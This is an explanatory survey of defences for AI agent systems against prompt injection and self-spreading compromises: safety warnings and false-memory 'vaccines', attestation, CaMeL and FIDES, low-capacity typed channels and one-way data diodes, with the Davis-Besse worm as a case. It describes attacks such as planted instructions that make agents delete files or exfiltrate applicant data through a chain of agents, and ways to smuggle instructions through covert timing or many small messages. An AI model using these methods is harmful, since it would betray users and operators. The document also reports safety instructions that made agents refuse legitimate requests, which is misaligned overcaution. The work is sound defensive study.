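Peigné and colleagues tried two safety instructions and two "vaccines", none of which mentioned explosions. The passive instruction told agents to watch for attempts to make them break their rules, and the active one also told them to alert the others. A vaccine is a false memory of having handled a suspicious request safely. In one example, the agent remembers receiving an urgent order to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. With the passive vaccine, the agent remembers ignoring such a request, and with the active one it also remembers warning a colleague.

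Each defence was tested in 36 simulations on each of five OpenAI models from 2024. Cooperation was measured separately by giving agents harmless but unusual requests and counting how many they accepted.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual requests accepted | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | −34.8 points |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | −26.4 points |
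| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | +0.4 points |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | +0.5 points |

The loss of cooperation in the paper's title came from the instructions. On average, the vaccines did not reduce cooperation by this measure, and the active vaccine protected the laboratory about as well as either instruction, with differences within the margin of error. A specific memory may work better because it shows the agent what a bad request looks like, whereas a general instruction makes anything odd seem suspect, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

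The averages hide large differences between models. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions, but its acceptance of unusual requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. GPT-3.5 had more explosions with either instruction than with none. GPT-4o-mini caused an explosion in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine. An operator would therefore have to test a defence on the model in use, and all of these models are now old. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting unusual requests is only a rough proxy for teamwork, and they did not measure whether the laboratory did less chemistry.

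### A three-sentence warning

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by researchers at EPFL and Anthropic, found a much stronger effect from a short warning. The experiment used a chain in which an infected agent met a new one, the two exchanged messages, and both then lost their conversation history. A compromise survived only if the new agent had written it into its files. Each agent could edit one file that the software inserted into its prompt each time the agent started.

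The researchers used a language model to write and repeatedly improve texts that would spread along the chain. These texts made agents advertise a cryptocurrency, tamper with a programming tool, delete a user's files or install unknown software. An agent that carried such a text in its startup file infected the next agent in 55% of encounters. When the text was only in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent failed to pass it on after restarting.

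The warning was three sentences in that startup file, saying that ideas which try to spread themselves had infected other agents, that the agent should help stop them, and that it should refuse any request to do something and pass it on. With the warning in place, none of the four texts spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat it by generating more than 150 new texts over 15 rounds, using full records of earlier failures. None spread beyond one agent. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its own startup file.

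This seems a much better trade-off than cutting off 50 healthy agents to catch nine compromised ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to defeat the warning and failed, but they used only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and they say that a jailbreak, a text that gets a model to ignore its instructions, might succeed. Written warnings also worked much less well in the OpenClaw experiments. One possible reason is that the texts in the chain had to include an open request to be copied, which is exactly what the three sentences instruct an agent to refuse.

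A warning against copying also leaves agents open to other attacks. A few warned agents carried out the harmful action and refused only to pass the attack on. That stops an outbreak but doesn't help the user whose files the first agent deleted. The warning probably wouldn't stop a leak through an intermediary either, like the one in the Microsoft test, because the target has no reason to see the request as something that spreads.

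The experiments also don't show how many legitimate messages a warned agent would refuse. "Stop using this tool and tell the other agents" is good advice when the tool is poisoned, but it also fits the warning's description of an attack. The safety instructions in the laboratory experiment made agents refuse legitimate messages, so an operator should test the warning on genuine alerts before relying on it.

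Adding the warning is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and leaves fewer compromised agents for a detector to find. But it is a poor substitute for cutting the links of an agent that can do serious damage. If every agent has the same model and the same warning, a text that defeats the warning in one agent may defeat it in all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once this happens, the operator has to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the rest will reinfect them.

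### Links that require proof

An operator can require an agent to prove its identity or what software it is running before opening a link to it, instead of looking for signs of compromise in what it writes. A signature only identifies the sender, so proving what software is running requires attestation. Usually, the computer calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and protected hardware signs the hash. The receiving system checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved value.

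*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies such a check to the model, its tools and its system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. In its tests, the check raised the share of attacks blocked from 0% to 100% for swapped models, from 81% to 100% for replaced tools, and from 27% to 100% for changed system prompts. According to the paper, hiding instructions in material the agent reads is a different attack.

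The mail agent at the waterworks, for example, proves in the morning that it is running the approved model, tools and prompt. It then reads the attacker's mail and asks the pump agent to stop the pump. If the pump agent demands fresh proof, the mail agent can supply it, because the attacker hasn't changed the model, tools or prompt. Only the text the model is working from has changed, and that text is supposed to change with every message, so there is no approved hash to compare it with.

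Attestation could be more effective against a lasting compromise. In the chain experiment, 88% of infected agents carried the text in their startup file. If the operator locked that file and included it in the hash, the next check would detect any change. But the agent could then no longer revise its own standing instructions, and the operator would have to approve a new hash for every legitimate update. A healthy agent would be cut off if the operator had not yet approved its update.

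Hardware can also be used to verify how a single reply was produced. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a wrapper program that runs an agent together with a guardrail, a filter that checks what goes in and out. Each reply comes with a signed record that identifies the wrapper and contains a hash of the reply, so the recipient can verify that the reply passed through that guardrail without seeing how the agent works. But the record is still valid if the guardrail misses an injected request.

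*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which covers agents on supercomputers, acknowledges that a hijacked agent passes identity and permission checks because its identity and permissions are genuine. It proposes continuously checking whether the agent's actions stay within an authorised boundary. This would catch a mail agent that started deleting files. A false request to stop the pump is harder to catch because requesting such stops is part of the mail agent's job, so the monitor still has to judge whether an ordinary-looking action is legitimate.

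The pump agent could instead require proof of the claim itself. With a zero-knowledge proof, a sender can show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) points out that a compromised agent can still write a false sentence but cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. For example, the mail agent might have to prove that the maintenance calendar lists a service visit on 14 May. If the calendar lists no such visit, the mail agent could not produce the proof, whatever the attacker wrote in the mail. But if the attacker can add a visit to the calendar, the mail agent can prove that the visit is listed, and the pump stops.

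## Agents that accept only restricted data from untrusted sources

A compromised mail agent can persuade the pump agent only if the pump agent reads the mail agent's text. Quarantine and attestation still let the pump agent read that text, and rely on judging whether the sender can be trusted. Another group of designs keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, so they don't depend on detecting the attack. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

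### One request, step by step

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tools. A quarantined model reads mail, files and web pages but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass from one tool to another without seeing their contents.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind paper found in Willison's pattern. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so a line planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan correctly and sends the document to the attacker.

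CaMeL adds software that tracks where each value came from. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model, which has seen only this request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
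2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value in the form of an email address. The interpreter records that this value derives from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching mail is always allowed, but sending it is allowed only if the recipient is trusted. For an unknown address, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

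If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it can only return an address. The program has no line that forwards a mailbox, and the email cannot add one. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, the policy check catches it because the interpreter tracks where the address came from.

### What CaMeL guarantees

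*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that an agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program that fixes which tools run, and in what order, for any values the tools return. CaMeL provides this property and also enforces the policy on every tool call.

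Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. Suppose an operator at the waterworks tells an agent to stop the pump if the contractor's email announces a service visit. The program has to contain a line that stops the pump, so a false email can trigger that line and supply the date. A policy that accepts only trusted dates would prevent this, but it would also reject every genuine date that arrives by email.

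The attacker can also corrupt a value without changing any of the agent's actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. If one email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, the agent can take the right steps and still send a useless message.

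The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL and similar systems trust the user, the planning model and the tools, and assume that the attacker controls only some of the data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a tool with a poisoned description. It also requires correctly labeled data sources, the right policies and an interpreter with no exploitable bugs. Even then, the planning model can misunderstand the user and write a bad program without any attack.

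### Passing work to another agent

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that connecting several protected agents does not produce a protected system. They asked three CaMeL agents to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the records, had a quarantined model summarise them and passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

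The first two agents wrote the same programs as without the attack, because their planning models never saw the records. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats every request from its caller as a user instruction. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The agents had no policies on recipients in this test. A policy that trusts addresses supplied by the user would probably not have helped, because the attacker's address appeared to come from the user.

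Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that this gap exists in almost any hierarchy of such agents if some tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each connection two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for values hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. They extended a standard benchmark to several agents and found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The real risk with CaMeL on each agent is probably higher than 0.2%, since an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

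Multi-CaMeL depends on the sending agent to put each value in the right channel. That works if the sender has read malicious text but its software is intact. If somebody has tampered with the software, the sender can put the attacker's text in the instruction channel, and the receiver cannot detect this. To be safe from a tampered sender, the receiver has to treat everything it receives from that sender as untrusted.

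### FIDES and the choice to look

The planner in FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one step at a time and does not need a complete program in advance. The software attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces takes the strictest label among them, following the cautious rule that Cohen discussed.

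When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can open the variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. Alternatively, the planner can ask a quarantined model a question about the hidden data and allow only a fixed kind of answer. For example, it can ask whether any of three emails requests a meeting and accept only yes or no. A policy may allow actions based on that answer because the attacker controls only one bit of information.

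Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. An ordinary agent with the same checks also let no attacks through, so the protection comes from the checks. The hidden variables allow the agent to complete more tasks while the checks are in place. The tested version did not include answers restricted to fixed types, so the results don't cover them.

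FIDES controls direct copying of confidential data, but an observer who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about that data. For example, if an agent pays a bill only when the account holds enough money, the payment reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would rule out most useful actions after the agent has read anything confidential.

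### Which tasks fail

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The gap depends heavily on the model. *Twin Agent* reports a rerun with Gemini 2.5 Flash in which CaMeL solved 30.9% and the undefended agent 61.9%. The rerun allowed the privileged model only three attempts at each program instead of ten, but CaMeL also solved only about 35% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original paper. CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program without seeing the data, and weaker models often can't. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that multi-CaMeL reduced task completion less as models became more capable.

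The results for FIDES show which tasks are hardest. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. "Do everything on my to-do list" is data-dependent because the steps depend on what is on the list, whereas "send my last three emails to a colleague" always takes the same steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

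| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES's task completion rate falls by about 46 percentage points in banking and Slack, where data-dependent tasks are common, but by only 16 in the office environment. Over all 97 tasks, it falls from about 82% to 52%. This fits the loss of up to 30% that Kolluri and colleagues give for deterministic defences, which enforce fixed rules instead of estimating whether a text is malicious.

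Many of the banking failures are by design. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants, so the policy blocks the payment. Other failures happen because the model makes mistakes, such as confusing variable names or opening a variable unnecessarily. Such mistakes mostly explain the travel result. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models will therefore recover some of the loss, but they won't make it safe to follow instructions in a file that an attacker may have written.

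In newer tests, CaMeL let through fewer attacks than a defence called PromptArmor, but the agent using it completed far fewer tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 cases, in which case the two defences differed by just two successful attacks. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an agent that summarises public web pages, but it is not enough on its own for an agent that controls a pump or a bank account, because an attacker may keep trying.

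### What the extra computation costs

CaMeL uses extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) because it generates a program, queries a second model, and tries again if the program fails. *CapLite* (2026) measured this token use in agents that use small language models. CaMeL processed 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, a defence that does not ask the model to write its own security program or rules, let through none and used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent.

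In that comparison, CaMeL and CapLite each completed only about 29% of tasks under attack. Three other defences completed 35% to 41% but let through 214 to 676 attacks. Most of the extra tokens therefore seem avoidable, but the loss of completed tasks remains.

The cost can be much higher for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, over 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, CaMeL added $5.40 in model fees and FIDES added $76.07. FIDES cost more because it processed nearly 52 million input tokens, compared with about 3 million for CaMeL. A planner that reconsiders after every step has to process its growing history each time, which probably explains much of the difference. Extra screen checks, meant to help tell real advertising banners from fake ones, raised CaMeL's cost to between $11.57 and $18.37.

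### Counting human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences. It compares the number of tasks a defended agent completes without help to the number completed by an undefended agent that may do anything. In practice, many companies require a person to approve an undefended agent's consequential actions. A defence that can prove some actions safe reduces the number of approvals, but the completion rate does not show this benefit.

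They therefore propose two measures of autonomy. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without approval, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with no limit on approvals.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the policies and tries to avoid actions that would need approval. The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

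| Agent | Completed without approval (TCR@0) | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. That is about one approval for every four completed tasks with Prudentia and one for every two with FIDES. Approval counts should always appear next to completion rates, because a failed task adds nothing to the count.

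Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user about data instead of actions. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, FIDES may need ten approvals after reading it. Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email, and the agent then treats it as trusted and does all ten jobs. That one decision carries more risk, because if the user overlooks an eleventh instruction hidden in the email, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

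Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve legitimate requests and stop attacks, but they also warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without reading. People may well pay more attention to 17 requests than to 48, but the experiments did not include human reviewers, so they don't measure how many attacks reviewers would miss.

### Admitting only fixed types of data

CaMeL hides untrusted values from the planner, so the planner can't reason about them. Opening a variable in FIDES reveals free text, which may contain instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design between these two. Its quarantined agent may send the privileged agent whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the designer has checked, but not free text. The privileged agent can send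 the quarantined agent any information, because the quarantined agent has no power to act.

They built three agents to test this. A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for the review's relevance. It uses the median of each score across the reviews. A calendar agent receives a list of possible meeting times. A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, the difficulty of the repair, and the file and line numbers where the problem may be.

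| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

For shopping and scheduling, the restriction doesn't measurably reduce performance, since the agent needs only a score or a time. In the third test, the restricted agent fixed 81 of the 180 bugs, while the undefended agent fixed 123. Bug reports explain in words what the program should have done, which a file name and line number don't convey. An agent with no link to the untrusted source may be useless. In a similar test in *Twin Agent*, an agent that received nothing from the bug report fixed no bugs.

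The designer has to find a format for each task, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one for bug fixing. A job that keeps changing would need a new format each time it changed.

The attacks in the table all tried to make an agent follow an instruction, and Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false information from their guarantee. A false review can still produce a score of 10. Taking the median score limits the damage from one false review, but not from an attacker who writes most of the reviews. A false bug report can likewise send the agent to a part of the program that works correctly.

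### How much fits into a restricted message

If a channel allows M different messages, each message carries at most log₂ M bits of information. Suppose the mail agent at the waterworks may send the pump agent only a day of the year and one of eight labels, such as "service visit" or "burst main". There are 365 × 8 = 2,920 possible messages, so each carries at most log₂ 2,920 ≈ 11.5 bits.

| Permitted content | Possible messages | Capacity |
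|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| One of eight labels and a day of the year | 2,920 | 11.5 bits |
| 100 characters of ordinary text | about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ | 657 bits |

Spelling with 26 letters and a space takes about 4.75 bits per character, so 11.5 bits can encode fewer than three characters, which is too few for a written instruction. An engineer can also check how the pump would respond to each of the 2,920 messages, which nobody could do for every possible 100-character text.

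*Twin Agent* tested a 100-character channel between two agents on bug fixing. One agent reads the bug report and sends short hints to the other, which can act but cannot read the report. The researchers wrote attacks for this design that made the first agent pass on a malicious hint word for word. When they tested that step alone, the attacks worked every time. In the full test, the second agent carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded.

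The agents fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as an undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost. That is far better than having no link, but 100 characters can easily hold a command to delete a file, which 11.5 bits cannot. Safety therefore depends on a detector and on the second agent refusing the command.

How much information an attacker can pass through a field depends on the range of values it allows as well as its data type. Any text can be written as a single whole number, and 100 characters need one with about 198 digits. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent an attacker from encoding instructions in them. A designer should limit the range of numbers for the same reason, for example by accepting only a score from 0 to 10, which has too few possible values to encode instructions.

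Capacity also adds up over time. A thousand of the waterworks messages carry about 11,500 bits, enough for around 2,400 letters. An attacker could spell out a 100-letter instruction in 42 messages, or six weeks at one a day. This matters only if the receiver stores the messages and something combines them, so the attack would not work on a pump controller that deletes each date after acting on it. An agent that keeps every message in memory and looks for patterns is at more risk. So is a model later trained on the log, since even plain numbers can pass on traits in training.

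FIDES labels do not track how information accumulates over repeated answers. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers together are still labeled "yes or no", although they carry two bits. A planner that asked 500 such questions would receive 500 bits, enough to spell out a short instruction. A designer who relies on each answer carrying little information should also limit the number of questions, or count the bits and stop at a fixed total.

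Low capacity offers much less protection if the receiver already carries a hidden instruction, as in Matsuoka's example of a poisoned release, because a single permitted message can activate it. Capacity also doesn't measure harm. A compromised mail agent can send "service visit" for every day of the year, and each message will be valid. To prevent that, the pump's software needs to limit the total number of stops, such as to two a month, and require an operator's approval for any more.

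## One-way links in industrial plants

A restricted channel still lets an attacker send the pump agent a false date. If the pump agent needs nothing from outside, the waterworks can block all incoming data and allow only outgoing data. Some industrial plants do this in hardware, with data diodes, to protect operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical processes.

### A link with no return path

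The simplest data diode is an optical fibre with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An ordinary network connection has both at each end. Because the diode's receiving side has no light source, an attacker who takes over every computer on that side still cannot send data back through the fibre. A firewall also restricts traffic, but it relies on rules, so an administrator's mistake can open it in both directions.

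Most network software can't use a one-way link directly. TCP, the protocol behind most web and file traffic, begins with a handshake in which each side answers the other. No answer can come back across a diode, so the connection never opens. Commercial diodes therefore often have a proxy at each end, a computer that stands in for the machine on the other side. At the waterworks, a pressure reading would travel out in four steps.

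1. The pump's control system opens an ordinary connection to the inner proxy, which answers the handshake and confirms each reading, as a database server would.
2. The inner proxy numbers the readings and sends them over the fibre without waiting for an answer.
3. The outer proxy receives them and adds them to a copy of the plant's database.
4. The mail agent queries the copy, and its questions go no further than that.

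The confirmation in the first step shows only that the inner proxy has the reading. If the reading is lost on the way out, nobody inside the plant finds out. The outer proxy can detect a gap in the numbering, but it can't request the missing reading.

One remedy for lost packets is to send everything more than once. Suppose the link loses one packet in 10,000 and the plant sends a million packets a day, so 100 go missing daily. If the plant sends each packet twice and the losses are independent, the link loses both copies of only one packet in 100 million, or about one every 100 days. But if the outer proxy crashes for an hour, it will miss both copies unless the plant sends the second one much later.

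A designer could also let confirmations back through and block everything else. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump works roughly this way, but the timing of the confirmations can carry information. An attacker who controls both sides and can make each confirmation prompt or late can send one bit with each. A million confirmations a day could carry as much as 1,500 passages of 100 characters, unless the device disturbs the timing.

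### What each direction protects

| | Data can only leave the plant | Data can only enter the protected network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Sending readings to the office | Bringing outside data into a network that holds secrets |
| What it stops | Commands, malware and injected text arriving over the link | Secrets leaving over the link |
| What still gets through | Anything a compromised plant computer sends out | Malware and injected text |

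The outward direction suits the waterworks, where the pressure readings aren't secret but the pump has to run correctly. It also keeps a compromised mail agent from infecting the pump agent through the link. A defence ministry worries more about theft, so the inward direction suits it better. A malicious program that enters through an inward diode can still delete files, but it can't report what it finds, and the attacker can't see the results of earlier instructions before sending more. Cohen's virus spread in the same direction, from a lower security level to a higher one.

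A one-way link is also stricter than a rule about who may start a connection. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends that all connections with a plant start from inside it. Outsiders then have no open port to connect to, but replies still come in, and a reply can contain an attack. For example, an AI agent that only makes outgoing requests can pick up a prompt injection from a web page it fetches.

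### Official advice for and against diodes

NCSC wants data to flow only out of the plant where possible. The simplest version uses UDP, a protocol that sends packets without expecting an answer, and network rules that block traffic in the other direction. For high-risk sites, NCSC suggests that operators consider hardware that enforces the one-way flow, because no misconfiguration can then reopen the return path. It also recommends copying the plant's historian, the database that records its readings, over a one-way link to a buffer network between the plant and the office, so that office systems query only the copy. NCSC presents all its principles as goals, not minimum requirements.

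NCSC's reservations concern the data a diode carries. If a diode brings untrusted files into a protected network, where a program checks them, the program has to read each file before it can reject it. A flaw in the parser, the part of the program that interprets the file, may let the file take over the machine during the check. NCSC therefore does not count this arrangement as a cross-domain solution. A cross-domain solution is a gateway that combines several controls so that particular data can pass in both directions between networks with different levels of trust, and NCSC expects its hardware to at least verify the structure of untrusted content.

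At the waterworks, a circuit could drop every incoming message except those consisting of a day of the year and one of eight labels. Badly formed data would then never reach the pump agent's parser, so flaws in the parser would not matter.

NCSC also describes an anti-pattern, a design to avoid, in which two diodes point in opposite directions. A designer might build this so that an application can receive requests and return answers. Software on the protected side reads the untrusted requests and coordinates the traffic. Even when both diodes work perfectly, the attacker again has a way to send commands in and get results out. The plant's safety then depends on that software, as it would with an ordinary cable.

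NCSC does recommend one inward use of a diode, which is to bring logs and recordings of network traffic into an isolated network for security monitoring. This data is hard to inspect for malicious content. If something in a log compromises the monitoring computer, it cannot get back out through the diode to attack the monitored systems.

In joint advice published with international partners in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), says diodes and cross-domain solutions are better than standard gateways if the operator designs, configures and maintains them properly. But it warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt the plant's operation, for example by dropping handshakes. This could happen if an engineer puts a diode into a connection that needs replies without adding a proxy to supply them. The sending equipment may then wait for an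 answer or report a fault, causing an outage. ASD's ACSC tells operators to get expert advice before installing a diode.

Under the Australian advice, a physically separate plant network must not share switches, routers or computers with other networks, and nobody should be able to control its backup power from a less critical network. A diode gives little protection if the office and the plant run on the same physical server, or if an intruder in the office network can switch off the plant's generator.

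### The nuclear rule

Nuclear plants face a stricter rule. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission press release (NRC 2003), the agency's regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or to only send data to them.

In a 2022 draft guide, NRC staff described an acceptable design with five levels of protection, with safety and security systems at Level 4. Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The staff prefer to enforce this with hardware, with the transmitter in the more protected level and the receiver in the less protected one. Gavrilas told the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that the final guide came out in February 2023.

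The guide describes an approach that NRC staff accept for meeting the binding regulation, which requires protection against cyber attack. A plant may comply in another way. The draft also allows exceptions in which a less protected system starts communication with a more protected one, if the operator justifies the need and analyses the risk.

The NRC staff don't consider even a perfectly installed diode sufficient, because an attacker can get round it through the supply chain, portable media, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment. The draft therefore treats a device as indirectly connected even if it is behind a diode or has no network connection. Staff should trace every cable from each critical device to its end and resolve any connection missing from the plant's records. Where they can't trace a cable physically, they may use an electronic test.

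### The worm at Davis-Besse

An incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had already shown why someone needs to trace the cables. According to NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected the plant's network on 25 January 2003. The worm, later known as Slammer, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software. It sent a 376-byte packet to one randomly chosen internet address after another, and any vulnerable server that received the packet began doing the same.

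The worm travelled by UDP, so it needed no handshake or reply. An inward diode that passed packets on unchanged would have delivered it as reliably as an ordinary cable. The worm was only 376 bytes (3,008 bits), about as much as 500 characters of ordinary English, so a limit on message size has to be tight to keep out a program that can take over a server.

The corporate firewall of the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear, blocked this kind of traffic. But a consultant who supplied some of its software was connected to the corporate network behind the firewall by a T1 line, a leased digital connection. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company, spread over the T1 line into the corporate network, and from there reached the plant network. There it produced so much traffic that the computers could no longer communicate.

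| System lost | From | For |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the main safety readings | 4.50 p.m. | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Plant process computer, which also helps operators monitor the plant | 5.13 p.m. | 6 hours 9 minutes |

The NRC did not consider the event significant because the plant's control and protection functions kept working, but it acknowledged that the losses burdened the operators. The reactor was also shut down at the time. Markey (2003), a member of Congress, was not reassured. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, he suggested that regulators had introduced the display system because monitoring equipment failed in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and he asked what would have happened if the reactor had contained fuel and been running.

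Markey also asked how the systems that do control safety had escaped the worm. A plausible explanation is that they were required to be isolated or only send data. But the NRC's notice doesn't establish the cause, so Davis-Besse is weak evidence that one-way links protected the reactor's controls. It is much stronger evidence that a link can stay in place after a warning about it.

In February 2002, eleven months before the infection, an NRC order had alerted operators to outside connections that bypass their protection. FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they were doing. According to reports that Markey cited, the T1 line stayed in place because those engineers never heard about the problem. They also didn't know that Microsoft had released a patch for the database flaw six months before the infection. Knowing about either the problem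 or the patch might have helped them keep the worm out.

An outward diode between the plant network and the corporate network would have stopped the worm even if nobody knew about the consultant's line. If the line had ended inside the plant network, though, the diode would have been as useless as the firewall was. Engineers who install a diode therefore still have to search for unknown links, but only in the network behind it. NCSC points out that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may not appear on any network diagram.

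Afterwards, Davis-Besse put a firewall between its two networks and required its network staff to document all external connections. The NRC took seven months to notify other plants. According to CBS News, the NRC said this was because FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged the disruption. CBS also noted that the recommended precautions were not mandatory.

### What a plant gives up

An outward diode, which only lets data leave the plant, blocks remote repairs as well as remote attacks. A contractor in her office can still see the readings that show a fault, but she has to drive to the plant to fix it.

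The plant also loses outside services that its computers may have used without anyone paying much attention. ASD's ACSC lists shared clocks, login systems and security certificates among the dependencies that operators should remove before isolating a network. An outward diode causes the same problem because it blocks incoming time signals. If the plant has no clock of its own, the timestamps in its records gradually stop matching those in the office's records, which makes an attack harder to reconstruct.

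Staff have to bring updates in by hand. The servers at Davis-Besse went six months without an available patch even though they had a network connection, and manual delivery is unlikely to be quicker. Missing patches matter less while the diode keeps attacks out, but if someone brings in an infected laptop, its worm will probably find many machines with old flaws.

Updates are usually carried in on removable media, such as USB sticks, which opens a new route into the isolated system. Operators often scan each stick on a separate computer first, a practice known as sheep dipping. ASD's ACSC warns that these scanners may miss their own updates during isolation. In its draft, the NRC accepts updates to devices behind a diode if the plant ensures that the updates contain no known malware and aren't altered on the way. The malware check gets weaker the longer the scanner goes without updates. The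 check for alterations catches tampering during delivery, but not malware added by an attacker who had already compromised the supplier when it produced the update.

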